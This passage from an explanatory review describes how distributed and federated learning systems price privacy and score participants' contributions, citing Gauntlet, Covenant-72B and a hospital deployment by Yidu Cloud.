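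The server needs each client's noisy parameters separately, which secure aggregation would hide, but it doesn't need to know how much noise each client added. It also needs to know how much each client values privacy, from past behaviour or the client's report. A hospital with unusual patients could pay more even if it added little noise, because its parameters would differ from the average anyway. Hong and Duan tested the prices only in simulations.

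### Contribution scores outside simulation

Some systems have paid participants for real training. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, trained a 1.2-billion-parameter language model with contributions from anyone who wanted to join. Their system, Gauntlet, measures the model's loss before and after applying a participant's update and pays in cryptocurrency tokens according to the results.

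*Covenant-72B* (2026) used Gauntlet for a 72-billion-parameter model. To save computation, a validator tests updates from only some participants each round and keeps a running ranking. It also assigns training data to each participant. If an update improves the model more on random data than on the assigned data, the participant gets a negative score, which discourages copying other participants' work. The validator sees individual updates, but they reveal much less than updates in a hospital consortium would, because participants train on assigned data.

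Contribution scoring is also used in hospitals. *Contribution-Aware Federated Learning for Smart Healthcare* describes a system that Yidu Cloud, a Chinese health-technology company, deployed in March 2021 and that has served eight medical institutions. The system scores each institution's contribution to the model's performance and sends the best intermediate models back for further training. The paper says that the scoring does not expose private data, which is a weaker claim than saying that the institutions' updates are hidden.
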